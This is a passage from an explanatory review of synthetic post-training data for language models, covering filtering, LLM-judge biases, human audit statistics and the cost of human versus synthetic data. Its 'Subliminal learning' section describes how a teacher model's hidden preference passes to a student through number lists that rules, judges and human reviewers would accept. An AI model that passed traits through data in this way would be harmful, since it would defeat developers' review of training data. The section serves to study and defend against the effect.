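To create preference data, Liu and colleagues used an LLM judge, the method NVIDIA had abandoned. The model being trained wrote four answers to each prompt, and gpt-oss-120b scored them for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The researchers paired the best answer with the worst only if the best scored above 6 and led by at least 2 points. This removes many of the close calls, where judges are least reliable, but it may also remove fine distinctions that the model could have learned from. To reduce the effect of the judge's bias toward longer answers, they also dropped pairs in which one answer was more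 than one and a half times as long as the other.

*NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that NVIDIA has used to make data for its Nemotron 3 models. A developer lists what should vary, such as topic, difficulty and writing style, instead of telling a model to "be diverse". For each example, a program draws a combination of these before the model writes it.

In one project, models wrote databases, requests for information from them, and the SQL queries that would find the answers. The databases had deliberate flaws, such as dates stored as text, to resemble real ones. Software checked each query's syntax, and five LLM judges scored each example.

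Other synthetic data teaches models to carry out tasks, such as searching the web. In one project, models produced 24,000 questions from 50,000 chains of linked facts in the open database Wikidata, and an agent tried to answer them by searching the web. Each successful attempt took about 12 searches or other tool calls. The developers kept the full record of these attempts so that a model could learn how to search as well as what to answer.

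| Material | Starting number | Number kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL examples | 300,000 candidates | 96,500 | 32% |
| Web searches | 50,000 chains of facts | about 7,000 | 14% |
| LLM-jp-4 mathematics answers, medium effort | 50,000 prompts | 35,774 | 72% |

A low share can result from a strict filter, a weak generator or a hard task, so these shares don't show which filter is best.

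Some synthetic examples no longer contain an answer for the model to imitate. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA generated about 9,000 tasks that require output in an exact format. During reinforcement learning, a program rewarded the model only when its output matched the required format. According to Greco and colleagues, training with this data raised the model's accuracy on one test of formatted output from 80.2% to 86.9%.

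### Six kinds of filter

The table lists the common filters in rough order of cost. A rule can check millions of examples on an ordinary computer, while an LLM judge requires running a language model on every example. A reward model is fairly cheap to run but expensive to build, because people must first rate thousands of answers.

| Filter | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Wrong format, excessive length, forbidden words | Faults of meaning |
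| Duplicate removal | Copies and near-copies | The same exercise in new words, or too many examples on one topic |
| Verifier | Wrong final answers, code that fails its tests | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, and errors in the key or tests |
| Grounding in a source text | Claims that the source contradicts or doesn't support | Errors in the source, and accurate but unhelpful answers |
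| LLM judge | Irrelevant, vague or plainly wrong answers | Subtle errors, small differences in quality, and mistakes the judge would make itself |
| Reward model | Answers that raters would dislike | Errors that raters tend to overlook |

Duplicates can be hard to remove because their wording may differ. Liu and colleagues began with 2,243 mathematics problems written by people and asked gpt-oss-120b for 100 variations on each, sometimes with a hint to change the names of the people in them. After filtering, they had about 150,000 problems, or 67 for each original. A search for identical text would keep two problems that differ only in a person's name. Some pipelines instead compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. How similar two problems can be before one is removed depends on the purpose, because a student may need several similar exercises to learn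 a method.

Verifiers are precise, but each tests only a narrow set of properties. The security company CrowdStrike used NeMo Data Designer to make training data for a model that writes queries in the company's own query language. The trained model's queries were valid 96% of the time but scored only 2.50 out of 5 for meaning. A filter that tested only validity would pass many queries that answer the wrong question.

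The answer key can also be wrong. While testing Nemotron-4, NVIDIA found 13 incorrect answers among the 30 reference answers for reasoning, mathematics and coding in MT-Bench, a widely used test. A training pipeline that filtered answers against such a key would discard some correct answers and keep some wrong ones.

In *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared a grounding check with a general quality score. They had three small models write questions and answers from passages of contracts, medical abstracts and Wikipedia, and deliberately spoiled about 20% of the results. An LLM judge did the grounding check by comparing each claim with the passage the generator had used, and gave the quality score by grading the answer without seeing the passage.

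The two filters mostly rejected different examples. For the middle-sized generator, 6.5% of examples failed only the grounding check, 38.6% failed only the quality score, and 21.6% failed both. The filters reliably caught answers that contradicted the source, but they caught only 24% to 42% of the examples with badly written instructions.

The quality score was also a poor test of whether a response was faithful to its source. In a separate set of 3,507 dialogue responses, only 14% to 45% of the faithful ones passed, depending on the judge. A developer who makes data from documents should therefore record which passage each example came from. The two stronger judges detected unfaithful answers slightly better with the original passage than with one found later by search, but the weakest judge did slightly worse.

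### The arithmetic of filtering

The accuracy of the filtered data depends on the share of answers that were correct before filtering, the share of correct answers that pass the filter, and the share of wrong answers that pass.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers and 600 are correct. A filter that passes 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones keeps 540 correct and 80 wrong answers, so 87% of the filtered data is correct. If the filter instead passes half of the wrong answers, it keeps 200 of them, and the share of correct answers falls to 73%.

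The same calculation is simpler with odds:

odds of being correct after filtering = odds before × (share of correct answers passed / share of wrong answers passed)

Here the odds start at 600 to 400, or 1.5. The filter multiplies them by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, which gives 6.75 to 1, or 87%. The multiplier depends only on the filter, so researchers can use it to compare filters that started with different material. Because a filter only multiplies the starting odds, even a good one can't make up for a poor generator. If only 20% of the answers are correct at the start, the same filter produces data that is just 53% correct.

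Adding a second filter with the same pass rates raises the share of kept answers that are correct from 87% to 97% if the two filters make their mistakes independently. But if the second filter passes every wrong answer that the first one passed, the only answers it removes are 54 correct ones, and the share falls to 86%.

Many pipelines ask the generator to try again when an answer fails, which also weakens the filter. If a prompt is so hard that every attempt is wrong, a filter that passes 20% of wrong answers will pass at least one of six attempts 74% of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, with their largest generator, a system that only retried up to five times caught 49% of the spoiled examples, while one that diagnosed the fault and tried to repair it caught 89%. The weakening effect of retries may partly explain this difference.

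### How well real filters work

PADMÉ, the system in which Chang and colleagues had people compare customer-service conversations, creates its labels before any judge sees the data. It prompts an AI agent to behave better in one conversation than in the other, for example by being warm in one and cold in the other. The agent doesn't always comply, so some labels are wrong. Two LLM judges compare each pair, and the system discards the pair if either judge disagrees with the label.

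The majority of human raters agreed with 73.3% of the labels on 150 pairs before filtering, and with 84.6% of the labels on the 104 pairs that remained afterwards. The filter therefore kept 88 of the 110 correct labels (80%) and 16 of the 40 wrong ones (40%). The ratio of these rates gives a multiplier of 2, less than half that of the filter in the worked example.

Almost all of the improvement came from one judge. The other discarded ten more pairs, and eight of those had correct labels. Both judges were small and cheap, and each finished pair cost about 2.4 cents. With so few pairs, the true agreement after filtering could plausibly be between 76% and 90%.

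Chang and colleagues then used 1,000 filtered pairs to test 25 models as judges. Each judge scored the two conversations separately, without knowing that they were a pair. The judges ranked 70% of pairs correctly on average, and the best, Claude Opus 5, ranked 85% correctly. The average was 74% for pairs meant to contain a good and a bad conversation, and 63% for pairs meant to contain a good and an acceptable one. Many errors were ties, and the weakest judge gave both conversations the same score 57% of the time. Some apparent errors may be due to wrong labels, since people disagreed with about 15% of the labels they checked.

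Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, evaluated a filter on test questions rather than training data. They had Llama 3.1 70B rate pairs of questions and answers about technical manuals from 1 to 10, and kept only those that scored 10. People had separately read 100 of these pairs and marked 24 as ill-formed, for example because they were vague or lacked context. The filter removed 17 of those 24 (71%). With a sample this small, the true rate could be from about 50% to 85%.

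The filter probably removed many good questions too. It discarded 26% and 32% of the items in the two full sets, which corresponds to about 29 of the 100 that people read. If 17 of those 29 were ill-formed, the other 12 were good. Removing all 29 would leave 64 good questions and 7 bad ones, raising the share of good questions from 76% to about 90% and multiplying the ratio of good to bad questions by about 2.9.

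Cleaner data doesn't always lead to a noticeably better model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a model on their data with and without filtering and measured how closely its answers matched the wording of reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best filtering raised the score by 0.016 when the smallest generator wrote the data, but by only 0.003 for the two larger ones, a gain that could easily be noise. Without any filtering, replacing the smallest generator with the largest raised the score by 0.05. A developer who can afford a stronger generator should probably try that before adding another filter. But matching wording is a weak test of accuracy, so filtering may have had benefits that don't show up in these scores.

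### Biases of LLM judges

An LLM judge has position bias if it tends to favour the answer shown first, or the one shown last. Suppose a judge recognises the better answer in 60 pairs out of 100 and picks the first answer in the other 40. If the order is random, it labels about 80 pairs correctly. Asking again with the answers swapped, as NVIDIA did, changes the judge's choice in all 40 of those pairs. Removing them leaves 60 pairs, all labelled correctly.

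Swapping works less well on a judge that guesses. In those same 40 pairs, a guessing judge would choose the same answer twice about 20 times by chance, and about 10 of those choices would be wrong. Swapping also doesn't correct a preference for longer answers. That requires a separate measure, such as the length limit in LLM-jp-4. Putting the answers in random order and asking once takes less computation than asking twice. It stops position bias from favouring one side overall, but leaves the individual mistakes in the data.

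A judge may also favour its own writing or that of related models. A model that makes a mistake while writing may well miss the same mistake while grading. Suppose a judge passes 20% of an unrelated model's wrong answers but 50% of its own. In the worked example, having the judge grade its own answers would then lower the share of correct data from 87% to 73%.

LLM-jp-4 is exposed to this risk because gpt-oss-120b both wrote the answers for SFT and decided which ones got full marks. For DPO, it graded answers from a model trained on those it had written. Full marks from the model that wrote an answer are weaker evidence than full marks from an unrelated judge. A developer can measure the difference by having another company's model grade some of the same answers, then asking people to settle the disagreements.

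### Loss of variety

Most filters check one example at a time, so they can't detect when thousands of acceptable examples are too similar. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, found a case of this when they used small models to rewrite web pages as mathematics problems with solutions. Qwen 3 followed the instructions perfectly in a sample of 1,000 outputs, while only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs had a complete solution. Yet models trained on a mixture of SmolLM2's data and ordinary web text scored higher on a set of benchmarks than those trained with Qwen 3's data, averaging 16.55 against 14.49 over four kinds of rewriting.

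The researchers attribute this to what they call template collapse. In the sample, 115 of Qwen 3's outputs began with the same text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. A filter that required a complete solution would have kept all of Qwen 3's sample and discarded about a third of SmolLM2's.

Variety may be only part of the explanation. SmolLM2's own training had included rewriting, and the link between rigid formatting and poor results across all the models was weak. The experiment also concerned pretraining, so the effect on post-training could differ. Even so, developers can easily check any dataset by counting how often outputs share an opening.

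Synthetic data needs to vary in subject as well as in form. Bhushan and colleagues tested two existing methods that use synthetic questions to teach a model the contents of documents. From one article about artificial intelligence, the generator wrote several questions about a short-term risk and only one about a long-term risk. The trained models often answered questions about long-term risks with short-term ones, even when given the right passage. On the set of articles that included this one, a model with no extra training answered 50% of questions acceptably when it could consult retrieved passages. After training with the two methods, it answered 43% and 39% acceptably. Each synthetic question might have passed a quality filter, so a developer also has to compare the number of questions on each subject with how much the source covers it.

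### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered that a model can pick up another model's preferences from data that has no visible connection with them, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied the effect in small open models, largely following the original design:

1. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
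2. A rule discarded any output that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers. They collected 10,000 valid examples for each dataset.
3. They fine-tuned a student model on the numbers. The student never saw the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each.

Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers after training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, compared with 8.9% without this training. The numbers don't refer to wolves, so a rule, an LLM judge or a human reviewer would probably not reject them.

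One explanation is that the instruction slightly changes which digits the teacher favours, and learning to reproduce those digits also moves the student towards the teacher's preference. Nief and colleagues cite a supporting experiment in which the effect disappeared when researchers excluded from training the points in the data where the teacher and student would have predicted different text.

The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power because it leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons, weakened with much smaller or larger ones, and vanished when the researchers trained the whole model. It also depended on the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The student that reached 50.4% had the same instructions in training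 and testing. When it was tested without them, it mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time. The effect did not appear with some animals, such as dolphins, or in another model, Llama 3.1.

However, the effect can be very large under the right conditions. When the standing instructions identified the Qwen model as ChatGPT in both training and testing, its rate for wolves reached 97.9%.

It isn't clear whether the same limits apply to bigger models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains them. The researchers did not find it when the teacher and student were built on different pretrained models. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by generating data with an unrelated model, as LLM-jp-4's developers did for SFT. Training a model on the output of its own earlier versions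 is riskier. Since the trait may be invisible in the data, the developer also has to test the trained model for it, using the same standing instructions as in training.

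## Checking synthetic data with a small human sample

Automatic filters let some faults through, so developers usually have people read a sample of the finished data. This audit often covers only 50 to 200 items, and the readers may be the researchers who built the pipeline. A few hours of reading can reveal that a dataset is badly broken, but establishing that it is good takes more work, because a result from 100 items has a wide margin of error when applied to the million they came from.

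### How practitioners check synthetic data

Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, interviewed 29 people from 14 American organisations between May and August 2024. Nineteen were building generative AI, and ten worked on its responsible use. Their most common check on synthetic data was to read some examples themselves, which they called "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". One person generated a dataset, scrolled through it and checked whether it made sense. Participants admitted this was hard to do consistently, especially when different colleagues took turns.

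Reading a few outputs catches some faults. One practitioner wanted a model to produce responses reflecting various stereotypes, but every response was about tacos. A single example in the instructions mentioned Mexican food and had overridden the rest. Anyone who read ten outputs would notice this, but if a fault affects one item in 50, a sample of ten will include it only 18% of the time.

A few teams did more, either asking doctors or safety specialists to review small samples or training a model on a little of the data to see whether it improved. Another team treated confidence scores above 90% from the generating model as a sign of high quality, although the practitioner who described this recognised that it was circular.

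Practitioners often put off checking because of deadlines. One told Kapania and colleagues that "people just don't want to do [the validation] right now" because everything was urgent. Another described several failed attempts to document synthetic data better. The interviews are from 2024 and cover too few people to show how common each practice is, but they help explain why audits are so small. Reviewers also can't read faster to keep up when a model writes ten times as much data overnight.

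### Four audits from 2026

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, built 28,683 test items, each with one answer that should meet every criterion in a rubric and another that should break only certain ones. People reviewed 100 random items and agreed with the pipeline's labels on 92% of them. The items average more than 11,000 tokens, so reviewing 100 means reading more than a million tokens.

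*Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to write scenarios in which values conflict, such as caution and risk-taking, and to label each choice with the value it reflected. Annotators checked 200 scenarios and confirmed just over 98.29% of the labels. However, they could see each label when they judged it. Schroeder and colleagues found that people agree with a model's labels more often when they can see them, so blind labelling would probably have given a lower figure. The percentage is also calculated per choice, so if errors are independent, a scenario with four choices has about a 7% chance of containing at least one wrong label.

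Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, used an LLM judge to filter five sets of test sentences made from databases of facts. Two annotators each reviewed 50 items per set, including items the filter had rejected. In every set, each annotator accepted at least 88% of the items the filter had kept. In the set with the lowest figure, the filter had kept only 25 of the 50, so 88% means 22 items. In another set, the filter kept 22 items while both annotators accepted 39, so it must have rejected at least 17 good ones.

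The fourth audit compared two models' judgements. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes training data that teaches an AI agent to delegate work without giving its helpers access to more files and tools than they need. GLM-5.2 generated 4,413 records and then judged them, keeping 2,871. The researchers had GPT-6 Sol assess 100 of the records, and the two models agreed on 91%. The researchers present this as a test of how much the choice of judge matters. The comparison can't reveal mistakes that both models make.

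A second judge that always repeats the first one's verdict adds no evidence, just as a second filter that passes the same wrong answers adds no protection. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, proved that a system which wrongly assumes its judges are independent can assign near-certainty to a wrong label as approvals accumulate. They also found conditions in which getting a new label helps but inspecting the existing one again does not. This is another reason to have auditors write their own label before they see the pipeline's.

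### From 100 items to a million

The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably consistent with a sample. If a share p of n items is correct, the interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. If people repeated the audit many times with new random samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The simpler "plus or minus" formula fails when a sample contains no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero.

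| Audit | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 92 of 100 | 85% to 96% |
| Richardson and colleagues, lowest set | 22 of 25 | 70% to 96% |
| Richardson and colleagues, highest set | 28 of 28 | 88% to 100% |
| *From Procedures to Permissions* (two models agreeing) | 91 of 100 | 84% to 95% |

If 92 of 100 items drawn at random from a dataset of a million are correct, the best estimate is that 80,000 items are wrong, but the true number could easily be between about 41,000 and 150,000. The size of the dataset makes almost no difference to the percentages, so a sample of 100 gives nearly the same interval for 28,683 items as for a million.

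Reading more items narrows the interval slowly. If 92% of a sample of 400 are correct, the interval runs from 89% to 94%, which is about half as wide as it would be for a sample of 100.

A sample with no errors doesn't prove that the dataset has none. If 3% of the items are wrong, 100 random items will all be correct about 5% of the time. A common rule of thumb estimates the highest plausible error rate by dividing three by the size of the error-free sample. A clean sample of 100 is therefore consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%, or 30,000 wrong items in a million. To show that fewer than one item in 1,000 is wrong, auditors would have to check about 3,000 random items without finding an error.

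The overall figure is even less informative about each part of a dataset. Medical items make up 13% of Li and colleagues' set, so a random sample of 100 would contain about 13 of them. Even if all 13 were correct, the error rate for medicine could still be about 21%.

These calculations account only for chance in which items are sampled. If auditors overlook half of the faults, a measured error rate of 8% means a true rate of 16%, and a bigger sample won't correct that.

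### Looking for weak spots and rare faults

A developer can make sure that people check enough of every part of a dataset by sampling each part separately. In *MOPD-Router* (2026), a model had labelled training examples as mathematics, code or instruction following. The researchers drew 100 examples at random from each category, and five people labelled each one independently. The majority agreed with the model on 87% of all 300 examples, but on only 76% of those it had labelled as code. The majority labelled the other 24 as mathematics.

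The overall figure of 87% applies to a dataset with equal numbers in each category. If code made up 60% of the data and the other two categories 20% each, agreement would be 0.6 × 76% + 0.2 × 99% + 0.2 × 87%, or about 83%. Anyone who samples the categories separately has to weight each result by that category's share of the data to get an overall rate.

Auditors need to search more deliberately for rare faults. Suppose a million medical answers include 100 that recommend a dangerous dose. A random sample of 100 answers has a 1% chance of including any of them, and auditors would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance. But suppose a program can pick out 2,000 answers that mention a high dose, including 80 of the dangerous ones. A random sample of 100 from those 2,000 would contain about four dangerous answers on average, and the chance of missing them all would be about 2%.

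This search shows that the problem exists, but 4% is not the error rate for the whole dataset. The search also misses the 20 dangerous answers that the program didn't pick out. Auditors therefore still need a random sample, and they should try several kinds of search, such as looking for unusually long answers or topics on which an error could hurt someone.

### Prediction-powered inference

A developer who already has an LLM judge's verdict on every item can use it to get more out of a small human sample. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, explain that the estimate of an average has two parts:

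estimate = average machine label on the items people haven't checked + average of (human label − machine label) on the items they have

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of a million items, and people check a random 400 without seeing its verdicts:

| | People accept | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 324 | 28 |
| Judge rejects | 8 | 40 |

In this sample the judge accepts 352 items, or 88%, and people accept 332, or 83%. The judge's acceptance rate is therefore about five points too high. Subtracting five points from its 90% acceptance rate for the whole dataset gives an estimate of 85%.

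The human labels alone would have given 83%, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. The combined estimate has a margin of 2.9 points. Matching that with human labels alone would take roughly 600 of them. The combined estimate is higher than 83% because the judge accepted a smaller share of items in the sample than in the full dataset, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of bad items.

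A poor judge can make the estimate worse. Suppose the judge and the people accept the same numbers as before, but the judge wrongly accepts 60 items and wrongly rejects 40. It now agrees with people on 75% of items, which is no more than chance would produce. The margin of error grows to 4.9 points. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by adjusting how much weight the machine labels get. Here it would give them almost none, so the estimate would be about as precise as one from the human labels alone. The paper finds that this version is essentially never worse than the original method or human labels alone.

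According to Song and colleagues, the items people check must come from the same population as the rest, so a developer can't have people check only the hard cases and use those to correct the total. The judge must also have been developed on other data. If a developer adjusts the judge's instructions until its ratings match people's on these 400 items, the measured correction will be too small. Using house prices, Song and colleagues showed that reusing data this way makes the intervals too narrow.

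The method also treats the human labels as correct, and it corrects only the average. In the example, the developer learns that about 150,000 items are bad but not which ones to remove.

### Sending only some items to people

Routing means using a program to choose which items people should label. It aims to select items where a person's label is likely to differ from the automated judge's and the difference would matter. Whether an emoji suits a reply is probably not worth asking a person, even if the judge's confidence is only 60%. A judgement that a dose is safe may be worth checking even at 95% confidence, because a mistake could do far more harm.

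Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested routing on two sets of preference data:

1. A language model labels every pair of answers, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels.
2. They rank the pairs by how much higher the reward model scores the answer that the language model preferred. A small or negative difference suggests a mistaken label.
3. Where the reward model contradicts a label most strongly, the system simply reverses the label. People start work at the edge of that region, where the right answer is less clear.
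4. The researchers train a new reward model on the human labels and the machine labels most likely to be correct, and repeat the process.

This matched the quality of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human work, which would be 60,000 to 70,000 labelled pairs out of a million. Models trained on the resulting data outperformed those trained on fully human-labelled data.

However, the reward model learns from the language model's labels. If the language model nearly always labels the longer answer as better, the reward model will learn to do the same, and the resulting mistakes will look like the most reliable labels. Xu and colleagues therefore have people check a few of the highest-ranked pairs, fewer than 0.1% of the data. If they disagree with many of the labels, the developer has to rewrite the instructions before continuing.

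Other experiments send a larger share to people. Jain and colleagues left about 15% of their factual sentences to people. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested a cheap labelling model called Jev. The plan was to keep labels when Jev's confidence was at least 90% and pass the rest to a person or a stronger model. On the median task, this would pass on 62% of items. The labels it kept were 81.5% accurate, below the researchers' 85% target.

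On a task about empathy, Jev labelled 78% of the items with at least 90% confidence, but only 38% of those labels were right. Sending only the doubtful items to human raters would have left most of the errors in place. Having raters check even a small random sample of the confident labels would have revealed the high error rate.

A router can also assign questions by type. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a model reads each question before anyone answers it and sends it to an AI unless it matches one of a few patterns on which ordinary people with internet access do better. Those questions go to a person. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system for labelling e-commerce data that first estimates whether a quick model answer is enough or longer reasoning would help. When neither looks reliable, it sends the case to a person, within a limit the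 developer sets on human review. The developer can then use the human labels to improve the instructions and the router.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) took nearly the opposite approach. Its annotators gave priority to clear-cut pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but leaves fewer hard cases in the data, which Xu and colleagues consider especially important when adapting a model to a specialised task. The annotators could also consult search engines and leading language models. That may have helped them get facts right, but it also makes their labels a weaker check on errors that models share.

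### How to audit a batch

Kapania and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of check, writing down the criteria, seeking out unusual cases and documenting how the data was made. The procedure below applies that advice and the earlier arithmetic. Its numbers are for a developer who can tolerate ordinary errors in up to 5% of items, and a different limit would need different numbers.

1. Choose the auditors. They should know the subject and should not have built the pipeline, because its builders know what an item was supposed to mean and may overlook what it actually says. At least two people should label some of the same items independently, so that the developer can measure their agreement.
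2. Write the criteria before anyone reads the data. These should explain what counts as an error and which errors are serious, with examples of both.
3. Draw 300 items at random from the finished batch. If a particular subject or language has to meet the limit by itself, draw 300 from that part.
4. Add targeted samples. These should include items from searches for serious faults and some that the filters discarded. If the pipeline routes doubtful items to people, include some that it didn't route. Keep the results separate from those of the random sample.
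5. Hide the pipeline's label until the auditor has recorded one. Auditors shouldn't ask a chatbot for the answer, and they need enough time to read each item properly.
6. Record both labels, the auditor, the time taken, and the type and severity of any fault. Also record how the item entered the sample, the source or original example it came from, and the versions of the model, instructions and filters. If one of Liu and colleagues' original mathematics problems had a fault, for example, its 67 or so variations might share it, and this record would let the developer find them.
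7. Accept the batch if the random sample has no more than 7 errors in 300, because the upper end of the Wilson interval is then below 5%. Reject it if there are 23 or more, because the lower end is then above 5%. For anything in between, draw another 300 and accept the batch only if there are no more than 19 errors in all 600. The second sample gives a bad batch another chance to pass, so the developer shouldn't keep drawing more until the result is favourable.
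8. Stop the batch if anyone confirms a serious fault, even if the overall error rate is low. Search for similar items, repair the step that produced them and audit the new batch with a fresh sample. Reusing the old one would show only that the developer had fixed the faults people had already found.

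## Choosing between human and synthetic data on a fixed budget

A developer with $1,000 for post-training data can buy several hundred human comparisons or about 100,000 synthetic ones. The better purchase depends on how much a model learns from each example, and two experiments support opposite choices. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) compared training sets of equal size and found that a small amount of human data was unusually valuable. Banerjee and colleagues (2026) compared training sets of equal cost and found that synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget where they tested both.

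### Equal numbers of examples

Ashok and May kept the size of the training set fixed and gradually replaced its human examples with synthetic ones. They used eight datasets, four for judging whether a passage supports a claim and four for answering questions about a passage. To make each synthetic example, they gave GPT-3.5 a passage and three examples from the human data and had it generate a new claim or question for the passage. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each mixture and tested it on human test examples from the same dataset.

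For the question-answering datasets, they measured how closely the model's wording matched the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Dataset | All human | 90% synthetic | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 47.9 | 44.5 | 18.2 |
| FairytaleQA | 39.3 | 38.1 | 30.1 |
| QAConv | 35.1 | 34.8 | 30.2 |
| ROPES | 67.0 | 71.0 | 62.1 |

Replacing the first 90% of the human examples with synthetic ones lowered scores by at most 3.4 points, and the score on ROPES rose. Replacing the last 10% lowered scores by 4.6 to 26.3 points. In a further test with 5,000 training examples, scores on these four datasets were 2 to 19 points higher, averaged over three runs, when the training set included 125 human examples than when it included none. The pattern also held when GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the synthetic data, though all the models used are now old.

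A few human examples may matter so much because they show the model the conventions of the test. The synthetic questions and answers were longer than the human ones and copied more of the passage's wording, which lowers a score based on matching words. Another of Ashok and May's experiments supports this explanation. They trained models on two fact-checking datasets and tested them on a third. Accuracy fell by 6 to 7 points as synthetic data replaced human data, but the decline was steady, with no sharp drop at the end. This suggests that human data was better overall, but that the first hundred or so human examples were especially valuable only when they came from the same dataset as the test.

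*Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) compared human and synthetic examples for classifying text in several languages. They worked about equally well up to roughly 100 examples. Beyond that, human data kept improving the model while the benefit of synthetic data levelled off. The paper suggests this is because human data is more varied. Variety can't be the whole explanation, because Ashok and May's synthetic data was about as varied as the human data and still produced worse models.

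### Equal spending

Banerjee and colleagues trained three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to give helpful answers and to summarise forum posts. For the synthetic data, another small model wrote the conversations and posts, and two candidate answers or summaries for each. A larger model then chose the better of the two. The human data came from existing datasets. The models went through SFT and then DPO, and an LLM judge compared their answers with reference answers to 2,048 test prompts.

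The researchers priced a human example at $1.30, based on an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for about 39,000 to 45,000 examples. A synthetic example cost 1.02 cents for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summaries, almost all of it for the judge's 32 votes on each pair. The full helpfulness set cost $1,068, including only about $16 for generating the text.

At these prices, $100 buys 76 human examples or about 9,800 synthetic helpfulness examples. Most of the benefit of synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars spent, while models trained on up to $1,000 of human data stayed close to their untrained performance on helpfulness.

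More synthetic data eventually stopped helping. For one model, Olmo 3, the helpfulness win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the synthetic budget reached $1,000, and the share of its answers that ended mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Counting unfinished answers costs almost nothing, so the researchers recommend it as an early warning, though a steady count doesn't prove that further training is safe.

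Human data caught up with synthetic data on helpfulness only at $13,000, which bought 10,000 examples, and only for Llama and Qwen. Banerjee and colleagues didn't test human helpfulness data between $1,000 and $13,000, so it could have caught up at well under $13,000.

On summaries, no amount of human data tested matched the best results from synthetic data. Llama won 59% of comparisons after training on $13,000 of human data and 72% after training on synthetic data that cost no more than $1,000. Small amounts of human data made Qwen worse. Its win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% with 230 human examples, and returned to its original level only after about 6,000. With 12,000 examples, costing $15,600, it reached 53%, well below its best result with synthetic data. A developer who ran a $300 pilot would have concluded that this human data was harmful and missed the later improvement.

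Splitting the money didn't help either. The researchers divided $13,000 between human and synthetic data, spending 95% to 99% of it on human data. On average, the mixtures almost always did worse than the better single source. For Llama's summaries, every mixture won between 52% and 56% of comparisons, less than either source alone.

### A human source that made models worse

The human datasets also differed greatly from one another. The best one for helpfulness was HelpSteer3, in which annotators compared chatbot answers under written guidelines. In all three model families, models trained on another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), performed worse than they had before the training.

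The judgements in SHP come from Reddit votes rather than hired raters. The dataset treats one comment as better than another if it earned a higher score despite being posted later. But people also vote for jokes and for comments that suit the forum. Because the text consists of forum comments, SFT on it also teaches a chatbot to write like a forum user. Banerjee and colleagues kept only four question-and-answer forums, required a clear gap in votes and used one pair per post, but SHP still lagged behind.

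Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, saw a similar difference in SFT data. They trained one model on 56,000 conversations from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced dataset, and another on 100,000 conversations that were about 93% synthetic. On MT-Bench, where a model grades answers out of 10, the model trained on mostly synthetic data scored 7.96 and the one trained on crowdsourced data scored 6.75. The researchers attribute the gap to the uneven quality of the crowdsourced answers.

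### Why the results differ

Price explains much of the difference. At Banerjee and colleagues' prices, 5,000 human helpfulness examples cost $6,500 and 5,000 synthetic ones cost $51, so each human example costs about 127 times as much. Comparing equal numbers of examples ignores this gap. A human example can teach a model more than a synthetic one and still be poor value at that price.

The tasks also differ in what the models had to learn. Ashok and May's models had to follow a particular dataset's conventions for answers, which a few examples can demonstrate. Banerjee and colleagues trained general habits of answering and summarising, which may not reduce to a short list of conventions that 76 examples could teach.

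This may also explain why mixing helped in one experiment and not in the other. Ashok and May saw large gains when human data rose from none to 2.5% of the examples. In Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness mixtures, people supplied between about 13% and 44% of the examples, because the synthetic ones were so cheap. Bringing a $100 synthetic set up to 2.5% human data would take about 250 human examples and cost $325. Banerjee and colleagues didn't test such a mixture, but they suggest studying small amounts of targeted human data in future work.

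Both experiments trained small open models with LoRA, so neither shows what would happen with a leading model. Banerjee and colleagues also generated their synthetic data with an 8-billion-parameter model. A stronger generator might raise the level at which synthetic data stops helping, which would make human data even harder to justify on cost.

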